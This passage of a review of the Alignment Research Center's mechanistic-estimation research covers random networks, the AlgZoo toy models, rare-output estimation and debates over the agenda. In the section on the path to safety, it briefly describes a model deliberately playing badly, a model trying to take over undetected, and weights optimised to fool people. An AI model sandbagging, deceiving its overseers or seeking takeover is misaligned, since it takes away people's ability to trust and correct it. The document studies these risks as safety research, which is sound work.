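ARC instead approximates $f$ by a polynomial in the inputs and writes it in terms of Hermite polynomials. The coefficients of degree $d$ form a table with $d$ dimensions, or a tensor. (ARC had run out of Roman and Greek letters, so it named these tensors after the Hebrew letter ש.) For a polynomial of degree 2,

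$$f(x) = a + \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,(x_ix_j - \delta_{ij}),$$

where $c_{ij} = c_{ji}$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The first three cumulants of $f$ are

$$\kappa_1 = a, \qquad \kappa_2 = \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}^2, \qquad \kappa_3 = 6\sum_{i,j} b_i c_{ij} b_j + 8\sum_{i,j,k} c_{ij}c_{jk}c_{ki}.$$

Each term multiplies entries from several tables and sums over the indices they share. Polynomials of higher degree have many more such terms, and in general the sum is infinite. The estimator can compute the average of $\psi(f(x))$ from the cumulants of $f$.

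ARC solved the problem of finding the coefficient tensors by supplying them as the explanation. The tensors fit as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ is less than $n_1$. For example, with a million hidden neurons, they fit for estimates up to about as precise as those from a million random runs. ARC also believes an algorithm could learn the tensors while gradient descent trains the network.

The unsolved part is adding up the terms. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough. Otherwise the estimator needs a fast way to calculate the large terms and identify those it can ignore. Neyman reported substantial but incomplete progress, and warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity.

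No full solution seems to have followed. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed learned MLPs as a key open problem, and thought solving it would probably require access to the training history. Even a complete solution to the two-layer problem would cover only networks with one hidden layer that is never trained.

### Very small networks trained on simple tasks

ARC has also tried to understand by hand networks whose weights were all set by training. Hilton (2026) released a collection of these networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each, in *AlgZoo*. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but failed.

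The family ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are *recurrent* networks, which read the list one number at a time and reuse the same weights at every step. With $d$ hidden neurons, the network updates its internal state $h$ by

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\big), \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

and after the last number it multiplies the state by a third matrix to get a score for each position. The highest score is its answer. Neyman expected even random recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate than random MLPs, because reusing the weights makes it likelier that interesting structure will arise.

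The 10-parameter network has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it only has to pick the smaller one. A version with weights that ARC chose by hand shows the method. Its first state is $(\text{ReLU}(x_0), \text{ReLU}(-x_0))$, which stores $x_0$ as a positive and a negative part. The next is

$$h_2 = \big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_0),\ \text{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)\big),$$

and the scores are $x_1 - x_0$ for the first position and $x_0 - x_1$ for the second. For the list 3, 5, these are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

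The trained network does nearly the same thing, but with less tidy weights. ReLU bends only at zero, so the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin. In each wedge, the second score minus the first is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$ for some positive $a_0$ and $a_1$. In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the network has to switch its answer. In these two wedges, the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048.

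This mismatch gives the error rate. It turns the network's dividing line away from the true one by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges. A full circle is 2π radians, so the network is wrong on a fraction

$$\frac{2 \times 1/4096}{2\pi} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of inputs, very close to the measured rate. Getting this figure from the weights takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

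ARC's test for full understanding is surprise accounting, which compares the total surprise with the amount of selection in training. *AlgZoo* counts the bits as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of 4 weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in the other 2 wedges | 22 |
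| What remains unexplained | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

Hilton considers 40 bits of selection plausible, since training probably had to tune the last two pairs of coefficients. But nobody measured the amount of selection separately, so the claim of full understanding still depends partly on judgement. Comparing the estimate's error with that of sampling avoids that judgement, and ARC now relies more on this comparison.

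Checking every wedge works only for the smallest networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the length of the list. The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's weights to reduce the number of checks. The estimate roughly matches sampling, and ARC used what it learned to hand-build a version that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

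The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC identified what some of its neurons do. After each step, two of them approximately follow the rule

$$A \to \text{ReLU}(A + B), \qquad B \to \text{ReLU}(x - A - B),$$

which makes $A + B$ the largest number so far, or zero if all were negative. If $A + B$ is 5 and the next number is 8, $A$ becomes 5 and $B$ becomes 3. Three more neurons calculate related quantities, including the largest number so far with one earlier number left out. This helps because leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

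ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, but it needs 22 hidden neurons, while the trained network uses only 16. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC couldn't account for in the trained network are densely connected to the others. ARC also had no way to track the errors in approximate descriptions like the rule above, so it couldn't turn its partial understanding of the mechanism into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

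Sampling can easily estimate the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. This takes ten thousand runs, or about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Hilton challenged outsiders to match sampling by working from the weights, and would consider success a major breakthrough. One estimate could be right by luck, so the test averages the error over many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. Readers who took up the challenge soon described more of the circuit, but they relied partly on observing how the neurons responded to inputs. A mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those responses from the weights.

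Hilton regards this manual analysis as a warm-up for methods that find the explanation automatically, so the failure doesn't show that ARC's plan can't work. But large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so any method that fully explains those models should be able to explain these networks too.

### Rare outputs of small language models

The closest ARC has come to a real application is an experiment on trained language models from before it adopted the goal of matching sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular unlikely word. (This is Gabriel Wu, a visitor to ARC, not Wilson Wu, who worked on the random MLPs.)

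The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, which read and write *tokens*, or pieces of words. The models score 48,262 possible tokens and always output the one with the highest score. The matrix that produces the scores has about 25 million parameters by itself, so the models are considerably larger than Hilton's figure of roughly a million parameters in the talk *Low Probability Estimation*.

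Wu and Hilton defined eight sources of random input, including strings of hexadecimal digits, English words, Spanish words, and Python code that ends in a colon. They drew each token independently, so the "English" inputs are strings of unrelated words. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each source to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to 65,536 runs, too few for most targets to appear even once in plain sampling.

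The two importance sampling methods draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours the target, then reweight each success to match the original distribution $p$:

$$P_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

If a tenth of the new inputs produce the target and their average weight is one in 100,000, the estimate is one in a million. One method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, which lets it find combinations of tokens that together produce the target. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

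*Activation extrapolation* can estimate the probability of the target without finding an input that produces it. Its better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the list of internal numbers just before the final scores. It splits each list into two uncorrelated parts, $a$ and $b$, and assumes they are independent. Any $a$ can then be combined with any $b$, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. QLD's estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target, which it counts quickly using a sorting trick.

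QLD ranked between importance sampling and plain sampling, and a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores did barely better than guessing the same number for every token. But the experiment wasn't a fair test of mechanistic estimation. QLD ignores everything before the last layer, as Hilton acknowledged, and it assumes that patterns in its sampled runs hold generally, which breaks the rule ARC later adopted for what counts as mechanistic.

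Wu and Hilton had two reasons to keep working on methods like QLD. First, importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour, as with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Second, training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, while training against a QLD estimate could offer something new.

### How the scoring affects the ranking

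Later work makes the victory of importance sampling less clear. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. An estimate of zero scores infinity, and many methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using a formula they fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that developers wouldn't have those probabilities in practice.

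Parulekar and Liu used the same models and inputs, but with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and so needs no such adjustment. The importance sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that searches over the model's internal numbers instead of over text. It reaches a rare event in stages, much as a probability of one in a billion can be written as nine successive chances of one in ten.

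When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD beat it, because guessing too high was then safer. These results are encouraging for methods that use a model's internals, but the new method still relies on random sampling and can reach internal states that no actual text would produce.

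The evidence is weakest for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" value itself has a typical error of about 48 per cent. Nobody has tested whether the results hold for models of modern size, for natural prompts, or for behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

Other researchers have studied more realistic behaviour by improving sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues in 2026 that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The method draws answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe and reweights them, which takes far fewer samples than sampling from the original model. After 2024, ARC instead turned to simpler networks with random weights, where it could develop the theory.

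### Inputs that developers know only from examples

All these experiments used inputs that a short program can generate. Developers have no such program for the requests people send to a chatbot, only a large collection of examples. Wu and Hilton suggested using a second model to generate realistic inputs. This would give the estimator a precise definition of the inputs, but the generator would be another trained network, and the estimator would probably need an explanation of that too.

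In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer proposes learning about the data from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. The justification is that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the natural world like this. This argument is less convincing for inputs such as jailbreaks, which people write to make a model misbehave.

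In Winer's simplest case, the input $x$ is a single number from a bell curve with known variance, say 1, and unknown mean. Developers have $T$ examples and want the average of $f(x)$. They could run $f$ on every example and average the results. Alternatively, they could use the examples only to estimate the mean, and then calculate the average of $f$ over the whole curve:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}x_i, \qquad \text{estimate} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu,\,1)}\big[f(x)\big].$$

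The squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ with both methods, but it is smaller with the second. If the true mean is 0 and $f$ is ReLU, it is about $0.34/T$ for plain averaging and $0.25/T$ for the second method. The gap is much wider for rare events. If $f$ is 1 when $x$ is above 3 and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.135 per cent, and plain averaging needs about 69 times as many examples for the same accuracy.

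The gain comes from assuming a bell curve, and a wrong assumption does the most harm in the tails. Suppose one input in a hundred comes from a curve three times as wide. The true probability of exceeding 3 is then about 0.29 per cent, but the estimate stays near 0.135 per cent however many examples the developers collect. Parulekar and Liu similarly traced some of their method's worst underestimates to wrong tails in the distribution they had fitted to the model's internal numbers.

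Winer believes the approach can also beat sampling with far richer descriptions of the data, such as a bell curve passed through an image-generating network with random weights. ARC has spent very little time on this. Winer thinks the problem, which ARC didn't know how to approach until recently, is now a series of limited technical questions.

### The distance to deployed models

The number of weights is only part of the difficulty. ARC can beat sampling on a random network with hundreds of thousands of weights, but not on a trained one with 432.

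| Network | Weights | What ARC can do from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random MLP, width 256, four hidden layers | 327,680 | Beat sampling |
| Smallest AlgZoo network discussed above | 10 | Beat sampling and explain the accuracy fully |
| Next AlgZoo network | 32 | Roughly match sampling |
| AlgZoo network that resisted analysis | 432 | Describe some neurons |
| Small language models | More than 25 million | Extrapolate from sampled runs, using the last layer |
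| Largest current models | Trillions | Nothing comparable |

A model with a trillion weights is about 30 billion times the size of the largest trained network that ARC more or less understands. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that such models differ from simpler computations only in complexity, and that a good explanation of them very likely exists. He is less confident that anyone can find it. Gradient descent produces behaviour far too complex for people to explain by hand, so ARC needs an automatic search for explanations that isn't much harder than training the model. Christiano thinks the chance that this is possible is below 50%. If ARC's approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

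## Disputes over what the theory has contributed

### Whether logic and statistics belong in one theory

In 2022 ARC set out to find one formal language for both proofs and estimates based on assumed independence. A visitor from academic mathematics left a work trial of about three months at ARC convinced that no such language exists. In a later post, *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, the visitor recalls this as a *motte-and-bailey* objection. The visitor thought ARC's examples supported only the undisputed claim (the motte) that presuming independence often gives good estimates, and not the more ambitious claim (the bailey) that one language could cover both proofs and such estimates.

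For example, a quarter of whole numbers are multiples of 4 and a sixth are multiples of 6, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/24 for multiples of both. The true figure is 1/12. The usual repair is to notice that all these multiples are even. Half of the even numbers are multiples of 4 and a third are multiples of 6, so the estimate becomes a sixth of the even numbers, or 1/12 of all numbers. But proving that this repair is right amounts to proving that the multiples of both 4 and 6 are exactly the multiples of 12, which makes the estimate unnecessary. The visitor concluded that simple patterns turn up in both logic and statistics without any theory connecting the two, just as the colours of cats follow predictable odds without anyone expecting a unified theory of statistics and cats.

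A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed the visitor's mind by showing that the no-coincidence principle could connect the two kinds of reasoning. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only if one component finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis or another component, which scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash, produces 100 zeros. A proof of the hypothesis would rule out the first event. Nobody can prove much about the second, but treating the 100 bits as coin flips gives it a probability of $2^{-100}$. A full explanation of why the circuit almost never outputs 1 needs both the proof and the coin-flip assumption.

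The post withdraws the claim that a combined theory is impossible but keeps several criticisms. It argues that no presumption of independence is the natural one for all circuits, so each use needs its own justification for the circuit in question. The visitor had sketched a proof that, under some assumptions, adding heuristic arguments to logic gives only ordinary logic with extra axioms. The post doesn't treat this as fatal, because equations in whole numbers can also encode any logical statement, yet mathematicians have useful methods specific to them. It calls the twin primes example mostly a distraction, because the hard mathematics of twin primes looks nothing like the mix of small proofs and statistical models that ARC needs for circuits. It also finds ARC's results too modest to show that the field is productive, and recommends studying particular systems closely instead of universal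 questions about logic and cryptography.

The retraction gives a good reason to think a combined theory could exist, but ARC has not yet demonstrated one. Its algorithm for random networks relies on default assumptions and never receives a proof as an argument. Neyman's circuit estimator does accept proofs, but it fills the gaps between them with somewhat arbitrary numbers. To answer the original objection fully, ARC would need an estimator that uses both kinds of reasoning on one problem and does better than either kind alone.

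### The path from the theory to safety

An older complaint is that ARC asked people to work on the theory before explaining what it was for. Christiano and colleagues discussed machine learning only briefly in the last appendix of their 2022 paper. They conceded that neither of their proposed applications was straightforward, and left most of the explanation to future articles. When ARC was next hiring, one commenter wrote that the only reason to drop other work for these problems seemed to be trust in a vision that ARC hadn't yet described. The commenter added that a problem isn't worth solving just because it's unsolved, since countless arbitrary mathematical statements are unsolved too. An ARC researcher called this a reasonable view, and said ARC had concentrated on designing estimators because that seemed to be the main technical risk.

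ARC has since published detailed plans for anomaly detection and for estimating rare failures, so the original complaint is out of date. Critics now object to the plans themselves, because each depends on something nobody can yet define or build.

Replying to Matolcsi in 2025, Hilton said that the best case for ARC's work rested on an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks. Hilton thought such a framework would probably be useful for something, for the same reason that people expect a complete account of a network's workings to be useful. This defence doesn't depend on either of the two planned applications, which would mainly serve to test the framework and which ARC could revise.

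Matolcsi asked for one valuable use of the framework that didn't require ARC to decide which facts about the world an explanation may take for granted. Hilton and others at ARC could think of only one, estimating the probability of a failure when both the failure and the inputs have exact mathematical definitions. They didn't find it compelling, partly because few important failures can be defined that way. Hilton's goal therefore still requires ARC to solve one of the problems that worried Matolcsi most, even though it makes the research worthwhile in more possible futures.

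Matolcsi's verdict was less harsh than the technical objections suggest. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains why more than a year at ARC left Matolcsi sceptical of the full plan. But Matolcsi saw a decent chance that the research would produce a neat practical technique along the way, as interpretability research had with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into simpler features. If the plan failed, Matolcsi thought people should judge ARC by the normal standards of interpretability research and not mark it down for having had a plan. Christiano's new answers in 2026 didn't resolve the disagreement, because Matolcsi no longer followed the work closely enough to engage with them.

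Another objection would apply even if ARC could explain every network. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that alignment is a relation among a model, the people it serves, their intentions and their situation. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and the model's weights don't determine which.

Christiano's reply to a different reader suggests how ARC might get around this. The reader had asked how an explanation could reveal that a chess program had decided not to play well in certain situations. Christiano answered that no output of ARC's system would contain the word "trying". But if developers asked for the program's chance of winning, the estimate would be lower in games where it wasn't trying, because trying is part of what makes it win. Developers could also ask for the probability that investigating an incident would turn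 up something that looked horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over.

This approach leaves people to judge what looks wrong, so it doesn't need a formal definition of alignment. It fails if a model can take over in a way that no investigation would uncover. Christiano has some ideas about that case but says they are far from complete.

### Credit for the results on random networks

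ARC's best evidence that its theory helps with deep learning is its method for beating sampling on wide random networks. That evidence is weaker if other researchers could have found the method without the theory.

Much of the method for propagating cumulants through a network already existed. Wu and colleagues describe a line of research on how uncertainty about a network's input affects its output, which is a different question. Gast and Roth derived formulas for passing means and variances through a network in 2018, and Wright and colleagues added covariances in 2024. The closest work is by Fischer and colleagues, who explained in 2022, the same year as ARC's paper, how to propagate cumulants through an MLP using effectively the same series of polynomials. Their program and error analysis, however, concentrated on means and covariances.

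According to Wu and colleagues' analysis, tracking covariances alone should beat sampling on a wide enough random network. Earlier in 2026, Kuang and Lin had published a version that calculates every covariance exactly, assuming that the neurons' inputs follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues expect the extra exactness to make little difference in wide random networks. If they are right, a method that could beat sampling on these networks had already been published, though only their analysis showed how quickly the error falls as networks get wider.

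The large literature on wide random networks was less likely to lead there, because most of it studies fixed inputs and random weights. Hanin's 2024 work on the cumulants of such networks' outputs also used fixed inputs and random weights.

ARC already had the general algorithm and a list of properties for a good estimator in 2022. But by Hilton's account, ARC found the details that made the algorithm accurate only by trying to outperform sampling, and people were trying to beat Monte Carlo methods long before anyone proposed a theory of heuristic arguments.

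On the other hand, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) target grew out of its theory. In ARC's overview, Winer says the matching sampling principle descends from older ideas such as heuristic estimation. The belief that good deductive estimates exist for every computation gave ARC a reason to keep improving the method on untrained networks, which have no practical use. The theory has also influenced research elsewhere. In 2025 Dunbar and Aaronson used wide neural networks as a baseline for ARC's no-coincidence conjecture and studied how covariances shrink with depth.

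ARC's theory deserves more credit for motivating the work than for producing the algorithm. Other researchers could plausibly have found the same algorithm without the theory, by extending covariance methods to higher orders and measuring the error against sampling. But they would have needed some reason to want that much accuracy on random networks, and the theory provided one.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

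Researchers who study networks' inner workings also disagree about how much they should try to explain. Proponents of *ambitious* interpretability want a complete account of how a network produces its behaviour, while proponents of *pragmatic* interpretability accept partial understanding that helps with a specific problem. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is a prominent pragmatist. In late 2025 his team announced that it had shifted away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards problems on which it could measure whether its methods helped.

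In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding of the structure a model has learned. As models grow, ARC plans to use more computing power rather than leave out detail, and it is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training does. Christiano considers this work very similar to the most ambitious interpretability research, which looks for explanations reliable enough to train a model against, but he thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed.

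Christiano's main argument for ambition is that partial tools may reveal problems that developers can't fix. If a tool shows that a model is misaligned, developers can adjust the training or add more monitoring, but further effort on either may eventually stop helping. They could also delay, but he thinks long delays would be very hard to sustain. An explanation that they could train against would give them another way to fix the model.

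The pragmatists can point out that ARC still can't explain a network with 432 weights. Christiano agrees that ARC can't yet succeed even with the simplest networks, and says he understands why people try something more pragmatic. He doubts that any existing interpretability method can explain the AlgZoo networks either. One commenter disagreed, and posted an AI-written summary of a tool that supposedly calculates the 432-weight network's exact accuracy from its weights. The code was private, so other readers couldn't check the claim.

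The pragmatists can also cite Christiano's own estimates. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the remaining cases the methods could work in principle, but developers might still apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, because using existing methods better would help in those cases and a new theory might not be needed.

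He still thinks the gamble is worthwhile. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and together they would greatly reduce the risk. Someone could accept these figures and still prefer pragmatic work if they thought the same few researchers could reduce the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points by improving existing methods.

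### Human theorists and formal problems

ARC also has to decide which problems are still worth its researchers' time. Hilton and colleagues think it was a strategic mistake to spend a person-year on their stronger conjecture, which an OpenAI model later disproved with a counterexample. They consider it a mistake even given what they knew beforehand, mainly because AI systems would "predictably" have had a good chance of solving such a formal problem soon.

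The word "predictably" links to *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a page of short posts where Hilton had considered it plausible that for several years AI would be vastly better than people at mathematics and other formal subjects but still worse at most white-collar jobs. That forecast was for the late 2020s or early 2030s, so it alone didn't imply that AI would settle ARC's conjecture in 2026. But an AI system doesn't have to be vastly superhuman to find one counterexample. About a year after the forecast, Hilton wrote that progress had, if anything, been faster than forecast.

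Formulating the conjecture was not part of the mistake. It was an attempt to find an exact substitute for the informal word "mechanistic", which is conceptual work of the kind ARC now favours. The AI system could take over the task of proving or refuting the conjecture, which had a clear end point. Lean could then confirm that the counterexample was valid, but ARC's researchers still had to work out what it meant for the rest of their plan. That required studying it closely enough to tell whether it revealed a fundamental obstacle or only depended on a loophole in the wording.

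AI systems may be able to automate other parts of ARC's research in the same way. In June 2026 Winer suggested dividing estimation problems among academics, with one person taking transformers and another taking Turing machines, which are a simple mathematical model of a computer. If a problem is clear enough to give to an academic who doesn't know ARC's wider aims, an AI system can probably work on it too. The exception is deciding whether the resulting method is mechanistic, because ARC has no formal test for that.

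Hilton expects AI to surpass people on purely formal problems, such as proving theorems, before the end of the decade, and advises mathematicians who share this expectation to make the most of the last few years in which their work has practical value. AI safety is one field Hilton suggests for this. Hilton doesn't think that ARC or the other groups hiring theorists have exactly the right ideas yet, and hopes that someone with a fresh perspective will notice something crucial they have all missed. On this view, theorists can contribute more by finding better ideas and definitions than by proving theorems about the existing ones.

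Christiano argues against waiting for AI systems that can do the conceptual work as well, because their help may arrive too late or be hard to use. He expects people to be busy with immediate threats when existing safety methods start to fail. AI systems may still produce poor conceptual research that only looks good in the short term, and people may struggle to understand even a correct solution quickly enough to trust it. He therefore wants ARC to do as much of the thinking as possible in advance, while automating its technical work. In August 2026, ARC was advertising for an engineer to lead that automation.

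The turn to conceptual work also makes progress harder to measure. ARC progressed fastest after it adopted a benchmark for testing whether a method worked, and no similar test exists for whether a new definition of "mechanistic" or "explanation" is good. The commenter who objected to the 2022 paper likewise found it hard to tell whether a set of definitions and open problems was worth anyone's time.
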